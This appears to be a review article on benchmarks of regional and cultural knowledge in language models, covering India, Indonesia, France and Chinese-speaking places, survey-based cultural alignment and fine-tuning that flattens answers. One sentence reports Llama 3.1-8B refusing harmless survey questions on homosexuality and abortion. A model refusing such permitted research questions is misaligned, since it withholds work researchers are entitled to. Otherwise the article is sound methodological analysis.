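Madhusudan and colleagues then tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one task they named the region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", and asked for a brief, one-sentence answer. They asked each model each of the 1,630 questions 30 times.

Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the models tested, marked the answers. An answer earned one point if it gave the same information as the gold answer and added nothing significant, half a point if it was partly correct, and no points if it was wrong. For the South Indian question, "bangles" would earn a full point and "cash" none. "Bangles, silver anklets and baby clothes" would earn half a point, because under the marking instructions additional information counted as a fault even when it was accurate.

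The models gave fully correct answers between 13.4 and 20.9 percent of the time. With half points included, all scored between 49.5 and 52.6 percent. Between 11 and 18 percent of answers were completely wrong.

The low rate of fully correct answers is due more to overlong answers than to missing knowledge. The team examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 had the core of the gold answer but added too much. Ten both added and omitted something, and one only omitted something. If that sample is typical, about 81 percent of all the model's answers contained the core of the gold answer, though only 14 percent were fully correct.

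The 81 percent may be too high, because some of the additions were doubtful. One question asked which colours people in West India avoid on religious holidays, and the gold answer was that they avoid black on auspicious ones. Claude's answer linked the avoidance of black to the new moon and mourning, and added that people avoid white during festivals. The team classed this as saying too much, though it arguably gets the custom wrong. The test also lacks a human score for comparison, and a participant from the South who listed three common gifts would have earned half a point too.

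When given the region a question was about, the models answered about as well for the East and West as for the North. The share of fully correct answers differed by only three to five percentage points between regions, and scores that included half points ranged from 49 to 54 percent.

### The default region

In the other task, Madhusudan and colleagues did not name a region. They told each model that the question was about "Indian cultural practices" and asked it to choose the most appropriate answer from a list. Each option was the gold answer for one or more regions, but the options were not labelled by region. The team used 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers, and again asked each question 30 times, with the options in random order.

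For the gift question, the options were jewellery, bangles, clothes and sweets. A model that chose jewellery earned one point for the North, and one that chose clothes earned half a point each for East and West. Central India's gold answer included both sweets and jewellery, but its option in the published example was sweets, so a model that chose jewellery earned it no points.

The team compared each region's points with what it would have received if the model had chosen at random:

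selection ratio = points the region received ÷ points expected from random choice

A model choosing at random would pick each of the four gifts a quarter of the time, so the expected score on this question is 0.25 each for North, South and Central India and 0.125 each for East and West India. A ratio above 1 over all 79 questions means the model favoured the region's answers.

| Region | Average ratio | Range across the eight models |
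|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.37 | 1.25–1.46 |
| North | 1.21 | 1.14–1.32 |
| South | 0.88 | 0.79–0.95 |
| East | 0.82 | 0.70–1.00 |
| West | 0.73 | 0.63–0.86 |

All eight models favoured Central and North India. The paper's abstract says they chose these regions 30 to 40 percent more often than expected, which fits Central India's average of 37 percent but not the North's 21 percent. Central India can be called the models' default region, meaning the one whose customs a model tends to present as those of the whole country.

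The statistical evidence for this default is weaker than it looks. The team's significance tests treated each model's roughly 2,370 answers as independent, although they came from only 79 questions. If a model gave the same answer every time it saw a question, the effective sample size would be 79. Even the largest test statistic, 209 for Qwen3-VL, would then shrink to about 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Models probably vary their answers somewhat, so the effective sample size is likely between 79 and 2,370. All eight models lean the same way, which is some reassurance, but a limited one because they all answered the same questions.

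A default can also be reasonable. The ratio weights the five regions equally, regardless of population. If the customs of Central and North India are the most common in the country, they are a sensible guess when the prompt doesn't specify a region. The models also could not reply that the custom varies by region, because the prompt allowed only a single letter. In ordinary use, a chatbot could say so or ask where the user lives.

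Madhusudan and colleagues offer three explanations for the default. Hindi, spoken mainly in North and Central India, has 10 to 100 times as much text online as languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. Models also break text in less common languages into smaller, less meaningful pieces, which makes it harder to learn from. Hindi-language media and Bollywood films also dominate the image of India at home and abroad.

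The team did not test any of these explanations. The evidence about the amount of text is the most persuasive, but a shortage of text should also make the models less accurate on questions that name the East, and they showed little sign of that. The Bollywood explanation is harder to defend because the industry is based in Mumbai, in West India, the region the models favoured least. Its films may still spread northern customs, but that would need to be checked.

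### Two earlier tests, in Indonesia and India

Madhusudan and colleagues describe INDICA as the first benchmark designed to test whether cultural commonsense varies within a nation, and they describe its results as the first empirical evidence of such variation. They name Indonesia as a country where others could apply their method. But Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) had already tested models on the customs of 11 Indonesian provinces in *IndoCulture*, which the INDICA paper does not cite.

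For IndoCulture, two people from each of 11 Indonesian provinces, all residents of their province for at least ten years, wrote short scenarios about topics such as food, weddings and death. Each scenario has three possible endings, and a model must choose the right one. The wrong endings had to be plausible, and could be correct in another province. In one scenario, an Acehnese man wears traditional dress at his wedding, and the endings differ in which blade he wears at his waist. The two writers from each province then answered each other's questions, and the team discarded those that the second writer got wrong. After further checks, 2,429 questions remained.

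The team also recorded whether each item was specific to its province, and about 76 percent of all items were. The writers had set out to describe local customs, so this figure does not measure how much of Indonesian culture is provincial. The differences between provinces are more informative. The share ranged from 58 percent in West Java to 90 percent in South Sulawesi. The low figure for West Java fits with BLEnD, where answers from West Java closely resembled those for Indonesia as a whole.

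Koto and colleagues tested 27 models, which are now old. They generally did better on some provinces, such as Bali and West Java, than on others. Telling the models the location improved their scores, especially for larger models such as GPT-4. A regional label in a question can therefore help a model use knowledge it already has.

*DOSA* (Seth, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier regional test for India. In it, 260 people from 19 regional subcultures named and described 615 objects and customs familiar in their communities. The team then tested whether four models could infer each one, and success varied considerably between subcultures. Madhusudan and colleagues cite this dataset and accept that it covers regional variation, but they class it as a test of facts rather than commonsense.

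INDICA's participants all answered the same questions, so researchers can measure how often regions agree. They can't do this with IndoCulture because its writers produced different scenarios for each province.

### Thirteen regions of France

In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test for the 13 regions of metropolitan France, which include Corsica but not overseas regions such as Martinique. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 4,354 multiple-choice questions from French documents that the team selected. Two volunteers reviewed a quarter of the questions and judged 89 percent of those correct. Another model, Claude Opus 5, used their verdicts as a guide to filter the rest. The volunteers also rechecked questions that more than 90 percent of the tested models got wrong, and rejected 41 of them. The final benchmark has 3,132 questions.

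Many of the questions are about places rather than customs. One is about which industry was over-represented among medium-sized companies around the town of Oyonnax in 2011 (the answer is plastics), and others cover population, transport and wildlife. A resident could follow every local custom and still get these questions wrong, so a low score for a region does not necessarily mean a model misunderstands its culture.

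The team tested 32 open-weight models, all fairly small, and three larger commercial ones. The best open-weight model, Luciole-23B, was trained mainly on French and answered 75.6 percent correctly without seeing example questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 95 percent, but it may have had an advantage because a related model wrote the questions. Published scores by region cover only the open-weight models, though an overall score of 95 percent leaves little room for large gaps between regions.

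Averaged over the 32 open-weight models, accuracy was highest for Île-de-France, the region around Paris, at about 64 percent. It was lowest for Centre-Val de Loire, at about 52 percent, with Occitanie and Pays de la Loire within about a percentage point of it. Centre-Val de Loire has only 137 questions, so its last place is uncertain. Accuracy on questions about France as a whole was about 68 percent, higher than for any region.

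The models averaged about 60 percent on Corsica, which is surprising because it has a small population and lies far from Paris. The contrast between regions was greater in a subset of 220 questions about regional words and expressions, where Luciole-23B got all 18 Corsican questions right but fewer than half of the 17 for Centre-Val de Loire. Corsican expressions may be easier to recognise because they are distinctive, whereas the French of the Loire valley has few features that outsiders talk about. If so, models do best on regions with strong reputations, which is the kind of knowledge that Zhou and colleagues expect talk about cultures to produce.

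Almeida Carneiro and colleagues attribute the regional differences to how much text about each region the models learned from. They point out that the ranking of the regions was stable across French, European and general multilingual models. But the ranking would also be stable if the questions about some regions were harder. The team wrote different questions for each region and did not report how well French people answer them.

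### One language in five places

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models on 2,607 questions about local expressions in Chinese, and it includes human scores. Native speakers from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia wrote the questions, and three linguists reviewed them. The benchmark mainly tests how much a single language label hides differences between these places, since each place still has one label for everyone who lives there.

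In one question, someone recalls that as a child they always ordered a cup of "kick ball" at the *kopitiam*, a local coffee shop. In Singapore and Malaysia this can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. The model must pick the replies that misunderstand the sentence, such as one that scolds the speaker for playing football indoors. Several options can be right, and a model scores only if it selects all of them and no others.

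| Place | Average of 11 models | Average after adjustment | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 58.8% | 81.9% | 77.6% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 56.6% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 56.2% | 73.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 35.2% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 39.7% | 42.7% | 57.7% | 79.5% |

Questions with more correct options are harder to get exactly right, and some places have more of these questions than others. Adjusting the averages as if every place had the same mix reduces the gap between Taiwan and Singapore from 29 points to 19 and puts Hong Kong last. The adjusted figure for Hong Kong is somewhat uncertain because the calculation starts from an unadjusted average of 45.3 percent instead of the 39.4 percent in the main results.

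Human scores varied by less than eight points between places, so harder questions can't explain most of the gap in the models' scores. Hong Kong's average is low partly because several smaller models scored around 10 percent or less, but DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, did about as well there as people did. Singapore was difficult even for the best models. SEA-LION, a model built for South-East Asia, scored 36.9 percent on Singapore, about half its score on Taiwan.

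Written style probably affects how well models do. The Hong Kong questions are mostly in Cantonese, which differs from standard written Chinese in vocabulary and grammar. Singaporean Chinese often mixes in English and Malay, but Zheng and colleagues found that models did slightly better on questions from Singapore and Malaysia when the questions mixed languages.

The team also told five of the models to answer as an expert, a technique called persona prompting. This improved the results in 20 of 25 combinations of model and place, with an average gain of almost four points for Singapore. Some errors may therefore come from models not using information they learned in training, but the gain is small compared with the gap.

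### Why the gaps do not point to country labels

No single kind of region gets the lowest scores in these tests. In France, models score highest on the area around the capital and almost as high on the island of Corsica. They score slightly higher on Taiwan than on the far more populous mainland. In Indonesia they do well on Bali, perhaps because so many people write about it. In India the models know the regions about equally well and differ mainly in which region they default to.

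A large amount of text, a strong reputation and a written form close to the standard language could each help a region in these tests, even if no dataset had country labels. A model trained only on unlabelled web pages might default to North Indian customs if Hindi speakers wrote most of the pages about India. A dataset that labelled northern customs "Indian" could produce the same default. The five tests can't separate these causes, because none of the teams varied a model's training data or checked which labelled datasets it had learned from.

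Madhusudan and colleagues used the word "Indian" in the prompt for both tasks. Comparing answers with and without that word would be an easy way to test whether the label itself pushes a model towards Central and North India. Testing the effect of labels during training would require fine-tuning two copies of one model on the same entries, with each entry labelled "Indian" for one copy and with the name of its region for the other.

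## Survey questions put to models

Researchers have often studied how a country's name changes a model's answers, mostly with survey questions about values and manners. These questions have no correct answer, so researchers compare the model's replies with those of people who took the same survey. A country label could make nations look more different from one another than they are, or make the people of one nation look too much alike. The evidence for the second distortion is stronger.

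### How researchers survey a model

Hofstede's survey includes a question about how important it is to have a boss you can respect, with five answers from "of utmost importance" to "of very little or no importance". A model that receives only the question gives its default answer. To find out what the model associates with a country, researchers add a persona prompt, such as an instruction to answer as an average person from Japan. They then calculate a cultural alignment score from the gap between the model's answers and those of the human group.

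The wording of the prompt affects how closely a model's answers match those of people in a given country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, for 13 countries, and measured how far each answer was from the answers people gave, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's answers to the plain English question were about 0.34 away on average. Saying that the user came from the country barely changed this. Telling the model to answer as a person from there reduced the distance to 0.31, and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it to 0.27. Prediction also worked best for two of the other models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only slightly with any of the three prompts. A poor result with a persona prompt therefore does not prove that a model lacks knowledge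 of how people in that country answer.

These distances can't fall to zero when people in a country disagree, because the model gives only one answer. If 62 percent of people choose the same one of several unordered options, even the best single answer is 0.38 away. The 2026 paper *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* also warns that a model's survey answers may support a value that its other text conflicts with.

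### Differences between countries

A model that caricatured every nation would place them too far apart. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found the opposite. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, made by combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations. One scenario was arguing at a party. Ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The team asked four models to estimate each society's average rating and calculated, for each scenario:

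spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies ÷ standard deviation of the survey averages across societies

A ratio below 100 percent means that the model understates the differences between societies. The team also calculated the correlation between estimates and survey averages, which shows whether a model correctly identifies which societies are more accepting of a behaviour.

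| Model | Average spread ratio | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

Students made up about 70 percent of the average sample, so the survey does not represent whole populations. The high share of students probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved the correlations.

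The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' argument that text about cultures records the differences people notice. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

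A model whose estimates have a small overall spread can miss many real differences between societies and still overstate the ones it reports. Someone who knows little about 90 societies should keep their estimates close together, and GPT-5's are arguably not close enough. As a rough calculation from the averages in the table, if GPT-5's estimates for two societies differ by one point on a typical scenario, the survey gap in that direction will average only about half a point (0.27 ÷ 0.49).

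The models also fail to distinguish some neighbouring or related societies. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries' ratings, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. In a test of 16 societies, prompts in the local language brought the spread of the models' answers closer to the survey's, but it remained too small. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States; for the fourth, the United States was the second closest. Yet these default answers were not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said.

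Earlier models also gave similar answers for different nations. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o, to answer Hofstede's 24 questions as an average person from each of 20 countries. Averaged over the models, the national profiles clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly all six dimensions. India seemed to be the best match, but only because its actual scores are close to the global average. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore used a different measure:

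deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average ÷ models' average distance from the country

A model that gave the global average for every country would score 1. The models scored 1.99 for the United States and 1.13 for Germany, but below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, which means they were less accurate for those countries than the global average would have been. The lowest score was 0.59, for Bangladesh.

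Persona prompts can also shift a model's answers without bringing them close to those of the intended country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) lists distances between models' survey profiles and those of six countries. Without a persona, GPT-5 was 87 points from the United States and 255 from Japan. With a Japanese persona, it was 318 points from the United States but still 253 from Japan. With an Iranian persona, it was 203 points from Iran but only 84 from China. DeepSeek-V3.1 did much better with a Japanese persona, which reduced its distance from Japan from 252 points to 98.

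Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, isolated the effect of the country's name. The study gave two small open-weight models the profiles of real respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 30 countries in this round. When the profiles given to one of the models, Qwen 2.5-7B, contained only gender, age and birth year, its simulated national averages were almost uncorrelated with the real ones (median correlation −0.03 over 42 questions). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52, and adding more personal details did not consistently raise it further.

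The country name therefore provides real information, but little that a simple rule couldn't. Averaging the survey results of a country's regional neighbours gave a correlation of 0.55 and came closer to the country's actual level than the simulated average did on 41 of the 42 questions. The simulated national averages varied only 22 to 28 percent as much as the real ones.

Some apparent errors that could be mistaken for false stereotypes about countries came from the answer format. Qwen ranked countries almost in reverse on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. A low number meant agreement, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers. In a follow-up test on 22 questions, explaining in words what each end of the scale meant largely removed such reversals.

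### Variety among people in one group

A model can rank countries fairly well but still fail to predict how people within a country differ. In Wang's tests, the median correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was at most 0.03, while a simple statistical model with five demographic variables reached 0.21. Qwen's answers had only about 60 percent of the spread of human answers, a loss of variety that researchers call flattening.

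In their influential paper *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied the flattening of social groups within the United States. They compared free-text answers from four 2023 models, including GPT-4, with those of 3,200 participants, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They found that the models tended to flatten these groups. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

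The same study found that models often answered as an outsider would. Some participants wrote as members of a group, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. On a question about what life is like with an identity, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues point out that a group's name is often attached to text about its members rather than text by them. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about talk of other cultures.

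Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing likely text, but that explanation is incomplete. In the invented country with three staple foods, a model does best in such training by giving each staple a probability equal to its share of the population, so perfect training would preserve the variety. The variety disappears if the model always gives its most likely answer, and later stages of training may also reduce it.

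Newer models still understate how much people's answers vary, some much more than others. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) gave six models the profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. Within income groups, the spread of GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions was 60 percent smaller than the spread of people's actual answers, compared with 59 percent smaller for Claude Sonnet 5 and 24 percent smaller for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each income group combined people from all the countries, so these figures do not measure how much the models understate variation within any one country.

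Some of this shrinkage is appropriate for a forecast. If a profile can explain only 16 percent of the variation in life satisfaction, the best possible predictions will have 40 percent of its spread, about what GPT-5.6 Luna produced. Such predictions would be sensible first guesses about individuals, but they would represent a population poorly because they would include too few very happy and very unhappy people.

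As in the survey, satisfaction in the models' answers varied more among poorer people than among most richer groups. However, all six models overstated how much average satisfaction rises with income, by between 10 and 31 percent. Models can therefore exaggerate differences between groups while understating differences within them.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) also found that simulated respondents agreed with each other too much and got differences between groups wrong. Their answers implied that Black people kept their windows open for less time than White people, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. They also missed a clear difference between city and county residents.

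The wording of a persona prompt can make a group's portrayal more or less stereotyped. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested five open-weight models on American ethnic and gender groups. Self-descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of a label such as "a Hispanic woman", and when it presented the person's details in an interview. Up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, although every prompt was in English. The study did not vary nationality, but it gives reason to suspect that an explicit country label can trigger stereotypes too.

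### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory to find out whether a group shares a set of answers when the researcher does not already know them. Suppose a researcher asks villagers to rate the seriousness of 20 illnesses. If the village has a shared view, people who know it well will tend to agree with one another, while people who guess will not agree with anyone in particular. The researcher can therefore infer both the shared view and who knows it from the pattern of agreement.

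Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to World Values Survey questions from ten countries on 12 topics. They first correlated each respondent's answers with everyone else's. They then looked for the single pattern that accounts for the most agreement, which statisticians call the first factor. The more closely a person's answers follow this pattern, the higher their "competence". The consensus answer to a question is an average that gives competent people more weight:

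consensus answer = sum of (competence × answer) ÷ sum of competence

The share of variance explained by the first factor shows how strong the consensus is. If the answers of every pair of people in a large group had a correlation of 0.3, this share would be about 30 percent. "Competence" here means only closeness to the consensus, so a well-informed dissenter gets a low score.

Pothugunta and Lalor did this separately for people and for ten language models, giving each model six different prompts per country. They use "consensus inflation" for cases where the models reach the same consensus answers as people but agree on them more strongly. The table shows four of the topics. A positive difference in strength means the models agreed with one another more than people did.

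| Topic | Same answer, mixed countries | Difference in strength | Same answer, less mixed countries | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | +23 points | 88% | +12 points |
| Religion | 100% | +17 points | 80% | +18 points |
| Science and technology | 36% | +20 points | 48% | +15 points |
| Happiness | 44% | −3 points | 36% | −31 points |

The five "mixed" countries, such as Malaysia and Peru, have high ethnic diversity, while the less mixed ones include Japan and Greece. The models agreed more than people did on ten of the 12 topics in the mixed countries and on eight in the less mixed ones. They showed consensus inflation on corruption and religion. On science and technology, they agreed strongly on answers that often differed from people's. On happiness they agreed less than people did, especially in the less mixed countries, so flattening did not occur on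 every topic.

These results provide little evidence about whether one model can simulate a varied population, because the 60 artificial respondents for each country were combinations of models and prompts, with no differences in age, class or region. Five of the ten models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, which may have increased the agreement.

### Whose answers resemble the model's

In most of these studies, a model had to speak for a country or a group. Wightman and colleagues instead gave ten models no persona and compared their default answers with those of all 50,116 respondents in the same European survey that Wang used. Each model answered 20 times, and the team kept its most common answer. The alignment score for one person on one question was:

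alignment = 1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's ÷ number of answer options)

On average, across all questions that every model had answered, Swedes were the best match and Bulgarians the worst, with a gap of 0.09. Adjusting the national samples to have the same mix of education, religion and other social characteristics barely reduced the differences between countries.

Country alone explained between 7.3 percent (Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in alignment, roughly as much as the 15 social variables together. Country and these variables combined explained more than either did alone, up to 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Developers who check alignment only by country would therefore miss differences such as the better match with richer and more educated people.

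The result depended on the questions. Wightman and colleagues separately analysed 21 items on basic values, in which respondents rate how similar they are to a described person. On these items, country explained much less of the variation in alignment for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and less than the social variables did. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, country explained much more than the social variables.

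All these percentages describe variation in alignment, not variation in values. Suppose a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If everyone in one country answers 3 and everyone in another answers 7, country explains all the variation in people's answers but none of the variation in alignment, because everyone is two points from the model. If instead everyone in the first country answers 5, while half the people in the second answer 0 and half answer 10, both countries average 5, so country explains none of the variation in answers but all the variation in alignment. The 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore can't be compared with the between-country shares that Taras and colleagues calculated for people's values.

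### The effect of a prompt's tone

Survey results can also change with details of the prompt that have nothing to do with culture. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions used for the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. The prompts told the model to answer as a human being, without naming a country, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, moved by no more than 0.11 units.

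Nguyen and Ahmad then compared this instability with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 measurable combinations of model and question. For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, so it could not be placed on the map.

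A high ratio can also arise because the models really are similar, so that even slight inconsistency in their answers makes them impossible to rank. The study is therefore stronger evidence against ranking models by culture than against the broad finding that they lean towards Western values. All ten models that the team could place were on the self-expression side of the map when the tone was neutral, although the team tested them only in English.

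Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models make societies look too similar held up better when the prompt changed. They repeated part of their test with a more direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100. Across the three versions and four models, the spread between societies in the models' answers was 39 to 55 percent of the spread in human answers.

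## What training on country-labelled data does to a model

Models already make nations look too similar when they answer survey questions. Developers have tried to correct this with cultural fine-tuning, further training on answers labelled by country or language. This often brings a model closer to people's typical answers, but it can also leave the model giving nearly everyone the same answers. It is much less certain that the labels cause this, because nobody seems to have tested them separately from the rest of the training data.

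### From survey averages to training examples

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and popular method. For 50 World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, migration and security, it used the average answer in each of nine cultures as the correct one. It defined each culture by its main language, so "Arabic" combined people in Jordan and Iraq, and "Spanish" combined people in Mexico and Argentina. The correct answer on whether men make better political leaders than women was "strongly agree" for Arabic culture and "disagree" for English-speaking culture, which meant the United States.

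Fifty examples are too few to train on, so GPT-4 reworded each question several times and replaced some words with synonyms, while the answer stayed the same. A filter removed rewordings that seemed too different in meaning, but it missed some, such as one that changed a question about making one's parents proud into one about bringing "vanity" to them.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numbers so that the supplied answer becomes more likely. The Arabic version's training data paired every wording of the question about leaders with "strongly agree" and did not show how many Jordanians and Iraqis disagreed, so the over-generalisation was in the examples before training began.

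The nine fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 cost about $6 each to train and scored 8.1 percent higher than the original on average. The 59 test sets were mostly for detecting hate speech, bias, spam and the like, so they don't measure whether a model still represents disagreement among Jordanians. Li, Sitaram and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5's answers tended to include several points of view, while their versions gave clear opinions. They count this as an improvement for users, but it may be a loss on questions that divide a country.

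Some of the gain may have little to do with culture. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained newer models on the same kind of data. The basic version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 23.8 to 27.2 points on similar tests, but its share of unusable answers also fell, from 20 to 15 percent. A version already trained to follow instructions also gave fewer unusable answers afterwards, but its score fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The survey data may have taught the basic model more about how to answer than about what people in a given culture find offensive.

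Adilazuarda and colleagues also checked whether the Korean version, for example, was the best at judging Korean texts. They divided each version's score on its own culture by the best score any version achieved on that culture, then averaged the results. Llama's average was 0.76, and it rose to 0.89 when they added everyday etiquette scenarios from NormAd. The 0.76 means that survey training often failed to help the intended culture. They instead interpret a low value as a sign that the cultures have become too alike, but if all ten versions behaved identically, each would tie for the best score and the average would be 1.

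### Higher alignment and lower diversity

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured the loss of variety more directly. They fine-tuned six open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, China, Jordan and Bolivia, they trained the models on the survey answers of 20 people and tested them on 80 others. Both groups answered the same 31 questions, and the team put each question to the models in three wordings. The persona prompt gave the person's country, region, sex, age, education, marital status and social class.

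Everything in the study depends on how similar two answers are. For questions with ordered options:

similarity = 1 − (steps between the two answers ÷ (number of options − 1))

For other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The two main scores, multiplied by 100, are:

alignment = average similarity between the model's answer for a persona and the real person's answer

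diversity = average of (1 − similarity) between the model's answers for two personas from different countries

One survey question is how much you trust people of another nationality, with four options. Suppose a Nigerian woman chose the second option, "trust somewhat", and a Bolivian man chose the fourth. A model that gives the third option for both is one step away from each, so each similarity is 1 − 1/3 and alignment is 67. Its diversity is zero, compared with 67 for the two people's answers. A model that swapped their answers would also have a diversity of 67, but its alignment would be 33. A high diversity score is therefore good only if the differences are real, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

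Fine-tuning raised alignment by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity fell below 11 for every model, compared with 37.9 for people.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Gave most common human answer, before | Gave most common human answer, after | Options used per question, before | Options used per question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 41% | 48% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
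| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 41% | 58% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 42% | 57% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 41% | 56% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 39% | 52% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40% | 55% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| People | 37.9 | – | 50% | – | 3.6 | – |

The team also trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian data, to see how much these mainstream cultures mattered. Diversity again fell sharply, to 0.5 for Gemma.

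### Which answer survives

Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models gain alignment by settling on the most common human answer. Their main example is a question about how often people attend religious services. People's answers covered all seven options, and 39 percent chose the most common one. After fine-tuning, most of the models' answers were that option. Qwen 3, trained without the American and Australian data, instead favoured an option that only 6 percent of people had chosen.

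The table gives stronger evidence for the collapse than for the majority explanation. Gemma used little more than one option per question, but that option was the most common human answer only 48 percent of the time.

The question about trusting other nationalities is one such case. About 54 percent of people answered "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is a safe middle position, close to most people's answers. But "trust somewhat" would have scored about five points higher on their own similarity formula. The models may instead have picked up a quirk of the training sample, which had only 20 people per country, selected by the team for varied answers.

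The human diversity score is also a questionable target. Suppose 55 percent of people in every country answer "yes" to a question and 45 percent answer "no". The countries don't differ, but two people from different countries will disagree about half the time, so human diversity is about 50. Zhang and colleagues set the models to give only their most likely answer. A model whose probabilities matched these percentages exactly would therefore always answer "yes" and score zero.

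Some of the lost diversity may thus have been false differences between personas, which would help explain why alignment rose. But false differences are unlikely to account for all of the loss. The personas included Jordanians and Chinese people, and religion is one of the topics on which countries differ most in the World Values Survey, so a well-informed model should not give nearly all the personas the same answer about religious services.

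### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is how neural networks learn. Training tends to produce simple, low-rank solutions, in which a network's activity varies along only a few independent directions. If fine-tuning can use only a few directions, common answers may take them up and crowd out rarer ones.

To look for signs of this, the team recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer of a model for every question, then pooled them across questions. In most cases, fewer than 10 percent of the original pool remained after fine-tuning. For most models, the new neurons numbered less than half the original pool. Fine-tuned models therefore seem to use a smaller and largely different set of neurons.

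This fits the hypothesis, but counting active neurons does not measure rank. The causation could also be reversed, since a model that gives everyone the same answer may need fewer neurons. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established the cause.

### Whether the country label is to blame

Each training example in *Aligned but Flattened* came from one person and included a region, an age and a social class, which is much more detail than a country label gives. The team also kept minority answers instead of averaging them away. The models still flattened, so flattening can happen without a coarse label. The study can't show whether a coarse label would have made it worse, because every model had the same detailed prompts.

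The diversity score also can't show whether the Nigerian personas became more alike, because it compares only personas from different countries. The team does report alignment for the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. It fell from 51.5 to 37.6 for Qwen 2.5 but rose for three of the six models. When the team left out the American and Australian data, it fell for all six.

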